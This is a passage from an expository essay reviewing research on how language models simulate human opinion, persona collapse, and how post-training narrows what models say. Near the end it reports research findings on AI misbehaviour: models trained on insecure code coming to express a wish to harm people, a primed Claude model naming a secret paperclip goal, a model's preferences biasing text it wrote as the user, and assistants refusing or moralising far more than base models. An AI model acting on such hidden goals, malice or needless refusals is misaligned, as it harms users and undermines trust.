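Adding new personas helped more than writing longer descriptions of existing ones. When Yao divided the twenty people into groups of five, 59 to 82 percent of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30 percent for random halves of the same model's answers without personas. When five personas held a discussion, they drifted towards consensus. Biographies increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by only 15 percent in these discussions, compared with 46 percent when each persona answered alone.

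A model needs variety to pass the second test, but variety alone isn't enough. Yao's measure doesn't capture whether real teachers hold the opinions the model gives them, or how many do, so an absurd opinion would raise the score. None of the seven models was a base model, so the results are about how to widen an assistant's range and don't show how wide it was before post-training.

### People whose traits rarely go together

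The test of links is hardest for people who don't fit their type. Such people are common. In Pew's data, 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) used the same surveys to build personas out of a demographic and an opinion. Some were congruous, such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. In others, the demographic made the opinion less likely, such as a liberal who wants to spend more on the military.

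Seven post-trained models wrote statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt or its opposite, and its judgments closely agreed with human raters'. On politics, the models supported the opinion in the prompt 92.5 percent of the time for congruous personas and 75.9 percent for incongruous ones. The gaps were smaller for race (89.1 and 81.2 percent) and gender (82.8 and 78.1 percent). The average gap across all three was 9.7 percentage points.

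When the prompt gave the political opinion without any demographic, the models got it right 91.6 percent of the time. The errors appeared when the prompt added a label associated with the opposite opinion. The rarity of such people in the corpus doesn't easily explain these errors. The prompt specifies that the person wants more military spending, and under the mixture equation that should rule out nearly all the authors who don't, however many of them are liberals. The models seem to have given the label too much weight relative to the explicit statement.

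Still, roughly three out of four statements from the politically incongruous personas supported the opinion they were meant to hold, so a user who knows which unusual combination to ask for will usually get it. GPT-3.5 produced the requested opinion most often overall, but its statements for a given persona were much more alike than those of any other model in the study, and they gave few of the reasons people have for holding that opinion. Liu and colleagues didn't include any base models.

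### Persona collapse

The personas in that experiment had only two traits. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 26 traits, from age, country and politics to hobbies and physical appearance, to invent 1,144 people. Eight models answered a standard 44-item personality questionnaire as each of these people, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

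They measured the coverage and complexity of each simulated population, among other things. Coverage is the share of real respondents who have at least one simulated person roughly as close to them as their nearest real neighbours are. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which similar people differ from each other. If everyone's answers followed from a single scale running from shy to outgoing, the complexity would be about 1.

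| | Coverage | Complexity | Gap between "high" and "low" personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the real population on both measures, a failure that Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. In all but one model, the simulated people also formed tighter clusters than the real ones did. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, produced personas that seemed very complex but almost never resembled a real respondent. Coverage and complexity hardly improved as the number of personas rose from 50 to 1,100.

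Six of the eight models had a complexity between about 4.6 and 6.8. The questionnaire measures five personality traits, and every persona had a low, neutral or high level of each. A complexity near five suggests that the models' answers depended mostly on those five levels, and not on the other details that would make one real high scorer different from another.

The last column shows the gap, in standard deviations, between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait. Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with those between human groups, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and note that psychologists would consider a gap of 2 huge. That comparison is too harsh, because the prompts told the personas to be high or low. When real people are sorted by their own scores on a bell-shaped trait, the top and bottom thirds are about 4 apart. But the five models that followed their instructions most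 closely had gaps of 7.7 to 13.7, about two to three times as large. Their introverts were all extremely introverted, and to nearly the same degree.

The collapse took another form on 131 moral dilemmas. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in answers, and on a socially sensitive question, the ratings from Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered around neutral. The researchers had no human answers to these dilemmas, so it isn't clear how much politics should have mattered, though half a percent seems low. CoSER-Llama-8B, the model whose personality answers had collapsed the most, used the widest range of moral ratings, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about it depending on which of the two tasks they tested.

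All eight models were post-trained, most were fairly small, and none was a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because these don't reliably follow an instruction to play a role, and they accept that they can't tell how much of the collapse comes from post-training. (In the two cases where they could compare a model before and after further training on role-play, that training narrowed the population even more.)

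### The same tests on base models

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these recent studies that included base models. It compared base and post-trained versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To avoid the problem of role-play instructions, it used prompts that a base model can complete, made up of a sentence about the person, a question with two possible answers, and a few worked examples.

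In one experiment, the researchers tested whether the models' answers reflected which way real groups differ, for example whether people who attend religious services often are more likely than others to agree with a statement. They compared groups by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering and whether people lived in a metropolitan area. They split Pew's respondents into two halves and found 141 clear differences in the first half, 95 percent of which ran in the same direction in the second. Base models got the direction right 54 to 70 percent of the time and post-trained models 57 to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Post-training made a statistically clear difference only in the Llama-3.1 family, where it improved accuracy.

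This is a weak form of the first test, because it checks only which of two groups has the higher average. The failure can't be due to assistants' habits, since the base models failed as well.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the post-trained models matched the full distribution of opinion in each group. Even after they used real survey results to correct each model's overconfidence, the models covered only 12 to 29 percent of the distance between a fifty-fifty guess and a perfect match. Naming the demographic group in the prompt, rather than just an American adult, improved the match only slightly, by 5 to 14 percent of that distance in the four models for which the researchers give figures.

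They also found that a trait had only 2 to 10 percent as much effect on a base model's answers inside a full profile as it had alone. Some reduction is reasonable, because the profile already hints at much of what the trait would add, but a loss of at least nine tenths suggests that individual details get lost, much as they did in the personality questionnaire. The effects of traits also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, so a persona that works with one wording needs testing again with another.

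These results are limited evidence against the persona-mixture reply. The models were far smaller than the GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used, and smaller models need more text before they adopt a persona. Volunteering and living near a city also reveal much less about an author than being a Democrat or a Republican does. The results show that small base models get little from such labels, but they leave open what a large one would do with several pages of a person's own writing, which is the case where the reply is strongest.

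### Describing a view and speaking from it

The evidence suggests that prompting partly reproduces a group's average answers. It works best for American partisans and others whose positions are widely discussed, and when the prompt reads like something a member of the group would say. It works less well with labels that mostly outsiders use and with categories that few people write about. A group's size matters less than one might expect, since models can match Black respondents better than White ones and still describe blindness as an outsider would.

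Assistants usually fail to reproduce how much people's answers vary, and in the larger tests they also did poorly at reproducing how those answers relate to one another. Neither question is settled for base models. GPT-3 did well on American politics, but the base models that Moon and colleagues gave life stories still fell well short of matching real survey results.

Meister and colleagues' results complicate the claim that a view is reachable. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 30 percent of a group opposes a policy, but answers in favor of the policy every time it is prompted to respond as a member of the group. The dissenting view must be represented somewhere in the model, or the estimate would be wrong. But this is the kind of knowledge a pollster has. According to the persona-mixture reply, the model can also write as one of the objectors, with their reasons and tone.

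A user can get around this by asking for the percentages, drawing an answer with a random number generator, and telling the model to argue for it. For three simulated people in ten, the prompt would state that the person objects. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that models usually comply with such a prompt, though less reliably if the objection is unusual for the group. But this method only helps a user who already suspects that the view exists or thinks to ask how opinion divides. Someone who just asks what the group thinks will get the majority's view.

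This method restores the spread on one question at a time. In the church, it would produce the right number of supporters for women preachers and the right number for grape juice, but it would pair those answers at random. To pair them correctly, the user would have to draw the first answer, have the model estimate how people who gave it divide on the second question, and continue through everything the person might have an opinion on. None of these studies tried that. The model would also have to predict how opinions go together within small subgroups, and Zhou and colleagues' models often failed to predict which of two large groups was more likely to say yes.

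## How post-training narrows what a model says and can be asked to say

Most of the models that did badly on these tests of fidelity were assistants, which developers make by training a base model much further. The base models may have had some of the variety that was missing in the tests, so the effect of this extra training on the mixture matters.

### Default collapse and loss of steerability

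Default collapse occurs when a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective. Steerability is how reliably a model takes up a perspective when told to. A model loses steerability when such instructions work less often, or work only if they are longer and more forceful.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) illustrates the difference between a narrow default and a loss of steerability with an assistant that suggests recipes containing animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. If it then switches to vegan recipes, its default is narrow but its steerability is intact. The persona-mixture reply claims only that prompts can reach the rarer perspectives, so it is compatible with a narrow default, but a loss of steerability is a more serious problem for it.

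A model can favour one side by default and still be able to answer for both on request, and the reverse is also possible. When Dierking and colleagues gently trained GPT-4.1 mini towards one side of various disagreements, it took that side by default almost every time, but it could still choose either side's answer on request for more than 80 percent of questions. In a model they hadn't yet trained towards either side, default answers to 50 survey questions that divide atheists from Protestants split 52 to 48, but the model could give both groups' answers on request for only 42 percent of the questions.

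Liu and colleagues had models write statements for unusual combinations of traits. They also compared each model's default answer to a survey question with the stance it was easier to steer the model towards. The two matched 51.5 percent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. So you can tell little from an assistant's answers to a political questionnaire about which views a user can get it to express.

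### Supervised fine-tuning and reward training

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so fine-tuning narrows the mixture to the extent that its examples are narrow. Consistent with this, experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) showed that fine-tuned models could end up less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data.

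Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead of examples. People see two answers and pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the main model to write answers that score well. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x, the training maximises

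$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the new one and r(x,y) is the reward for answer y. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. The number β sets how much the reward counts, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective but learns straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

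The best possible π has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big)$$

which is largest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π*. The new probability of an answer is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward).

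### What a reward does to the mixture

If the starting model is a persona mixture, its probability for an answer is a sum over personas, and the exponential multiplies every term of that sum. Adding up each persona's terms over all its possible answers gives its new weight:

$$w_a^{\text{new}}\;\propto\;w_a\;E_{y\sim a}\!\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

Here w_a is the persona's weight given the prompt, before reward training. Reward training multiplies w_a by the average of exp(β × reward) over the answers the persona would give. It also makes the better-rewarded answers more common within each persona.

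Rewarding one trait therefore changes the weight of every trait that goes with it. Suppose the raters in the bypass town reward letters only for a calm tone, and most of the people who write calmly oppose the bypass. The model will come to write letters against the bypass, although nobody rated a letter for its opinion.

Because the formula averages an exponential of the reward, it also gives more weight to personas whose answers vary in quality. If one columnist's answers always get a reward of 1, and another's get 0 half the time and 2 the other half, their average reward is the same, but at β = 3 the formula multiplies the first columnist's weight by 20 and the second's by 202. As β grows, only a persona's best answers matter. Dierking and colleagues prove this for the case where each answer belongs to a single perspective.

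When there are just two perspectives and each earns a constant reward, the formula reduces to

$$\text{new log-odds}=\text{old log-odds}+\beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in reward. The reward does the same work as evidence in a prompt, except that it is there whether or not the user types anything. The table shows how often the model expresses the rewarded perspective when Δ is 0.1.

| β | Starting at 55% | Starting at 45% |
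|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 77% | 69% |
| 20 | 90% | 86% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.2% |

By β = 50, it hardly matters which perspective started ahead, and the same is true of author concentration. The 36-to-1 gap between Pew's heavy tweeters and everyone else is 3.6 nats, which a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of the others would cancel at β = 36. Post-training can erase the advantage of prolific authors or make it overwhelming, depending on what the raters prefer.

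A slight majority among raters is enough to produce such a gap. Reward models usually learn scores such that the logistic function of the gap equals the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If 55 percent prefer it, the gap is log(55/45), or about 0.2. A model that started out evenly split would then choose that answer 55 percent of the time at β = 1, matching the raters. It would choose that answer 88 percent of the time at β = 10 and 98 percent at β = 20. Low-temperature decoding exaggerates majorities in much the same way, but a user with access to the temperature can raise it, while nobody outside the company can reset β.

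### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters also seem to prefer conventional writing, a tendency known as typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2025 study led by Zhang (not the Zhang of the chess study) found that raters tend to favour answers that a base model gives a high probability, even when the competing answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have the same bias.

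To see the effect, suppose the reward contains an extra term α log π₀(y | x), so that answers the starting model finds likely score a little higher. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

with r now standing for the rest of the reward. Raising probabilities to a power greater than one is what a low temperature does, applied here to whole answers. With αβ = 1 and no other difference in reward, the model in the invented example would go from 78 percent yes to 93 percent, the same as at a temperature of 0.5.

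Raters' preference for familiar text gives prolific authors a second way to influence the finished model. An answer is likely under the base model partly because people who wrote a lot wrote things like it, so raters who prefer familiar text would increase those authors' influence even if they had no view on the question. But the finding holds correctness fixed, which is easier to do for facts than for opinions. A rater who likes conventional wording may still dislike a conventional opinion.

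Other evidence points to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by another Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, repeated answers to the same question all meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, because of the model's probabilities rather than decoding. But TruthfulQA asks factual questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, so developers should often want the same answer every time.

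*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training narrows a model's own writing, making it more predictable, but barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when it judges other text.

### Training models on one side of a disagreement

Comparing released models can't show which part of post-training caused a change, because companies train for many things at once. So Dierking and colleagues ran the training themselves. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions from the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede. These dimensions include individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for structure.

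For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, for twelve runs per method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held out about half of the questions from training, including every question about work and family.

The researchers then measured three things on the held-out questions. The default was the answer the model preferred when the prompt mentioned no value. For steerability, they described one end of the dimension in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. They counted a question only if the model obeyed for both ends. For recognition, they asked the model which of the two answers expressed a given end, again for both ends. They also removed the answer options, let the models reply in their own words, and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is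 neutral.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the twelve runs. The last column shows the same models after a further round of training on the recognition task alone.

| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
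| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Own words: default (7 = trained side) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Own words: follows instructions (7 = fully) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

(The 50 percent and the 4.0 are balanced by design, because every dimension has one run in each direction.)

After one-sided training, the models chose the trained side's option almost regardless of what the prompt asked for. Steerability fell to 27 percent after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. On questions about work and family, which were left out of training, it was about 1 percent, so the models had apparently learned to favour a value and not just a list of answers.

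Most of the damage was specific to multiple choice, where the models had become practically unable to take the other side. When the researchers told them to argue for that side in their own words, the average score fell from 6.3 to 5.1, which still leans towards the requested side.

Reward training had similar effects. With DPO, the default collapsed at every setting of β, but steerability stayed above 80 percent at β = 0.5 and fell below 25 percent at β = 20. With RLHF, the models took the trained side on 52 percent of questions at β = 5, 69 percent at β = 20 and about 90 percent from β = 50 upwards. The percentages at low β are lower than the formula suggests. A typical reward gap in these runs was between 0.3 and 0.5, which at β = 20 comes to at least 6 nats, but a short training run need not reach the optimum. When the RLHF models answered in their own words, the loss of steerability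 followed the length of training rather than β, and the models trained at β = 10 ended up harder to steer than those trained at β = 1,000.

They also simulated raters who disagree, by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With a quarter of the preferences reversed, the default at the strongest pressure was as one-sided as with unanimous raters (93 percent against 92), because the reward models still preferred the majority's answer on almost every question. With 45 percent reversed, the default reached only 70 percent. The reward models in these runs preferred the majority's answer on only about two thirds of the held-out questions, and the trained models seem to have adopted the reward models' preference on each question. This is consistent with the 55/45 calculation, which concerns a single question.

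The reversals were random, whereas a real minority of raters would disagree consistently and for reasons. A reward model might learn those reasons, but if it gives each answer a single score, it would still have to rank one side's preferred answer above the other's.

### Whether the opposing view was gone

A model that doesn't give the opposing side's answer may be unable to tell which answer that is, or it may know and decline to give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. Most of the questions on which steering failed were also ones on which recognition failed, and refusal accounted for only a small share. When they trained the Llama models on recognition alone, steerability came back as well, from near zero to over 90 percent after a small number of training steps, while the models mostly kept their one-sided default. (About 13 percent of the replies in the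 models' own words were malformed by then.)

One-sided training may teach a model to choose the trained side's option whatever the question. This explanation is simpler than the model forgetting the other side, and it fits the results at least as well. A model with this habit will fail both the recognition test and the steering test, even if its knowledge of both sides is intact. The same models could still argue for the opposing side in their own words, and a little practice at reading the question restored their performance on the two tests.

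Two other results count against recognition as the whole explanation. Before training, Llama followed instructions for both sides on 88 percent of questions but recognised both sides' answers on only 76 percent, so it could sometimes be steered on questions where it failed the recognition test. When the researchers repeated the experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that losing recognition makes a model less steerable, and that the two kinds of prompt had similar wording.

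The quick recovery supports the persona-mixture reply in one respect, because it shows that the opposing perspective was still in the model, as the "gears" argument would predict. But ordinary users can only prompt the model, not retrain it, so they may not be able to get that perspective from it.

The reward formula alone doesn't predict the loss of steerability, because it applies separately to each prompt and none of the training prompts asked for the opposing side. If training had added a fixed bonus of 10 nats to one side on every prompt, a user could offset it with another 100 tokens of evidence at 0.1 nats each. How the network generalises determines how far the bonus spreads to prompts outside the training set and whether it stays fixed.

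The main limit of the study is that the training was one-sided on purpose. Real post-training mixes many aims, usually including practice at following all sorts of instructions, and the researchers don't offer their setup as a description of deployed models. GPT-4.1 mini had also been through OpenAI's own post-training before they started, so its results show what further training does to an assistant. Each configuration was a single run. The experiments establish that ordinary training methods can destroy steerability, and they leave open how much of it ordinary assistants have lost. (Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that keeps the mix of perspectives close to a chosen target.)

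### Base models compared with the assistants made from them

Kang and colleagues compared released models, which are closer to what people use. They had seven open base models, and the assistants that developers had made from them, continue real conversations in place of a human participant. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI models (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of dialogues in which people plan trips or make bookings (DialOp and MultiWOZ). They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely the distributions of two collections of text match. A score of 1 means the two are statistically indistinguishable.

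On Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, most of the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97. The assistants did worse. These are the ranges for the six pairs with full published scores:

| | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

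The base model was closer to human text than the assistant trained from it in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were on MultiWOZ. On the planning and booking dialogues, though, the base models were also far from human text.

The assistants also predicted human writing much less accurately than their own. Perplexity measures this as the number of equally likely next tokens a model is in effect choosing between. On Reddit, the assistant Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 86 on what people wrote and 3.3 on its own replies. Its base model had a perplexity of 13 on what people wrote and 21 on its own replies. Across eight replies to the same Reddit thread, the base models produced the equivalent of more than six distinct ones, and the assistants between three and five.

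One of the trip-planning dialogues shows the difference. The person playing the traveller had a list of private wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When asked how they were, the person said they were fine, and so did the base model. The assistant said it was good, in town for the day, and looking for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

In terms of the mixture equation, Kang and colleagues think that post-training largely stops the context from changing the speaker's personality. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because they told the assistants to play the user but had the base models continue the transcript. The comparison also concerns how people talk, and a model could capture that while getting their opinions wrong.

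An assistant can still pick out human-sounding text that it wouldn't write. When Qwen3-14B chose among replies written by a Mistral base model, the Reddit score was 0.93, compared with 0.73 when it chose among its own.

Kang and colleagues describe the uniform assistant voice with a phrase from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang, Chai and colleagues on how similarly language models answer open-ended questions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites evidence that panels of models converge on such questions. If so, someone who asks another assistant for a second opinion may get the same answer.

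### Opinions that assistants avoid

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested attitudes more directly, using six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each prompt described a person by identity and attitude, such as a Christian who dislikes atheists, and the model completed that person's opinion. The identities covered gender, race, religion, sexuality, political party and, as a control, favourite colour.

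The base models gave an opinion consistent with the stated attitude nearly 80 percent of the time. The assistants did so almost 20 percentage points less often, even with an added instruction not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant. Given the same prompt, the assistants moralised in about 40 percent of replies, compared with 1 percent for the base models. The base models refused 2 percent of the time, and with some prompts the assistants refused up to ten times as often.

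The gap in consistency was widest when the person disliked the group. When the person liked it, the assistants and the base models behaved much the same, and when the person was neutral, the assistants were slightly more consistent. The gap nearly disappeared for political parties and was among the largest for favourite colours, where the assistants often declined to give any opinion about people who like orange. When the researchers asked for the same people's views on cargo shorts, the assistants did marginally better.

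So these assistants had become more likely to avoid giving opinions about groups of people, especially hostile opinions, but no worse at playing people in general. Many of their lapses were "won't" failures, unlike those in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, probably because companies train assistants to refuse and Dierking and colleagues didn't train theirs to. Most people would be glad that an assistant avoids insulting atheists, but someone who wants to know what a hostile neighbour thinks, or a researcher studying prejudice, can't assume that its answer is representative.

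Lyman and colleagues then compared the models with real people, using the profiles of 1,322 Americans who had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans in an earlier survey. The assistants followed the four-word format better, since most base models kept writing after the fourth word. The assistants' lists were also closer to people's in how seldom they named social groups, but further from them in how extreme the words were. Compared with people's lists, the assistants' were too positive and the base models' too negative. Both people and base models described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and this difference was much smaller in the assistants' lists. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for every purpose.

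### Why reward training can also make a model easier to steer

Liu and colleagues found that their reward-trained models took up the requested stance more often than models with only supervised fine-tuning, which looks like the opposite of Dierking and colleagues' result. The last column gives the average distance in meaning between statements a model wrote for the same persona.

| Training method | Supports the requested stance | Distance between statements |
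|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.1% | 0.53 |
| DPO | 87.8% | 0.45 |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 0.38 |

These figures rank kinds of post-training against each other. Liu and colleagues tested no base models, so the figures don't support Lyman and colleagues' reading that post-training as a whole makes a model easier to steer. Differences between the methods may also reflect differences in training data, because all the models in the table started from Llama 2 but Meta had trained the RLHF versions on different data from the rest.

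Both results can hold because the reward depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to better instruction-following. If a prompt asks for a liberal who wants more military spending, and raters reward answers that comply, then the term βΔ favours the requested stance, and more reward pressure makes the model easier to steer. In Dierking and colleagues' training, no prompt asked for the other side and the reward always favoured the same side, so nothing in the training kept the models responsive to such requests.

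The amount of training may matter as well. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues, which found that models' reliance on information in the prompt that contradicts what they have memorised first rose and then fell during instruction fine-tuning. They also cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks. The tests differ too, since Liu and colleagues judged statements in the models' own words, a format in which Dierking and colleagues also found a much milder loss than in multiple choice.

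In Liu and colleagues' study, RLHF improved steering towards stances associated with liberals and women more than towards those associated with conservatives and men. The RLHF models expressed the requested stance more often, but as they did so, their statements became more alike.

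## Whose voice the default assistant has

Post-training narrows a model's unprompted answers, so most users hear only its default persona. The worry about prolific authors is partly a prediction that this persona will sound like them, but its voice could also come from journalists, encyclopedia editors and other professional or reference writers, from the people who rate answers, from the companies that write guidelines for their models, or from earlier AI systems whose answers end up in later systems' training text.

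### What each source predicts

The table shows what the default should be like if one of these groups supplied most of it, and what should then change it.

| Source | What the default should be like | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent posters | Heated, partisan and sure of itself, leaning whichever way heavy posters leaned | Less social media in the corpus |
| Professional and reference writers | Even-toned and informative, with opinions common among educated writers | A different mix of books, news and encyclopedias |
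| People who rate answers | Opinions typical of the raters' age, education and religion | Different raters |
| Companies' guidelines | Whatever the current guidelines ask for | New guidelines |
| Earlier AI systems | Much like existing chatbots, whichever company trains the model | Removing AI-written text |

A polite, balanced answer could come from any source in the table except the first, so the tone of today's assistants is weak evidence of which source produced it. Experiments that change one source and keep the rest fixed are better evidence, but few exist. The sources also overlap. Raters can be following guidelines on what to reward, and a chatbot whose answers end up in a training set got its manner partly from raters.

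### How a voice with 1 percent of the weight becomes the default

Reward training multiplies a persona's weight by the average of exp(β × reward) over its answers. Suppose a persona has 1 percent of the weight, and its answers always earn 7 more than everyone else's, in units of β × reward. Its odds rise by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{7}\approx 11,\qquad \frac{11}{1+11}\approx 0.92$$

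The persona now supplies about 92 percent of the answers. Ordinary training pressure can produce this share. At β = 20, it takes a reward gap of 0.35, which a reward model would learn if raters preferred the persona's answers 59 percent of the time. Rarity still matters, because the same advantage would lift a voice with a millionth of the weight to only about 0.1 percent.

If two personas receive the same reward, the formula multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Alexander expects later training to outweigh anything an essayist adds to the corpus, but on this calculation it does so only on matters where it rewards some personas more than others. On other matters, prolific writers should keep their advantage.

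Reward training can change which prolific writers the model speaks for. In the bypass town, suppose calm letters make up 1 percent of the text, and 70 percent of them oppose the bypass, compared with 30 percent of the other letters. Before reward training, the model opposes the bypass in about 30 percent of its letters. If training gives calm letters the advantage of 7, that share rises to 67 percent. Among the calm correspondents, one who wrote nine letters still counts nine times as much as one who wrote a single letter.

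So the prolific authors most likely to influence the default assistant are those who already wrote rather like a good assistant. Textbook authors and encyclopedia editors are more likely to have written that way than people who argue on Twitter.

### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the persona-mixture view to post-training. They credit the basic idea to Andreas, Janus, Shanahan and others. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, which they call the Assistant. Each training answer works like evidence in a prompt, by raising the weight of characters who would have given it. The Assistant should therefore resemble whoever would have written the training answers, even if such people wrote very little.

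Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training with unexpected side effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that slipping security holes into somebody else's program is what a malicious person would do, so the models learned to act like one. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the models didn't become broadly malicious, presumably because a well-meaning programmer would also write it if asked.

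Other examples bear more directly on where the default voice comes from. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which managed sales from a vending machine, promised to bring a customer's order over itself and said it had a navy blazer on. Marks and colleagues attribute such statements to the human characters in the pretraining text. The probabilities learned in pretraining seem to have carried over into the assistant, since nobody at Anthropic is likely to have rewarded the model for claiming to wear a blazer.

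The researchers also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. A fairly small circle of writers probably produced much of the early discussion of AI takeover, so this could be another case like Cicero and the word "republic". But the researchers had suggested that the model had a secret goal, so the example concerns a role that the prompt called up, not the default assistant.

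Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and their observations don't settle the question. The underlying network might have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant, or it might be a neutral simulator with no goals. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. This suggests that the default persona depends mainly on the chat format.

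In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. When heads meant the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near fifty-fifty. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced what the model wrote as the user.

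They have two further doubts. Internal features that a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. And as companies do more post-training, models may learn behaviour that no character in the corpus had. A simpler difficulty in identifying whose voice the default assistant has is that the character could have come from any row of the table.

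### Nearer a generalist than a zealot

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the default persona among other characters. They told three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the answers in which it played the role well enough, which gave them a point in a high-dimensional space. They computed another point for the model's ordinary answers.

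The roles differed most along a scale that was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical and theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default persona was almost at the consultants' end of this scale and somewhere in the middle of the other main scales.

| | Roles nearest the default | Roles farthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | Fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
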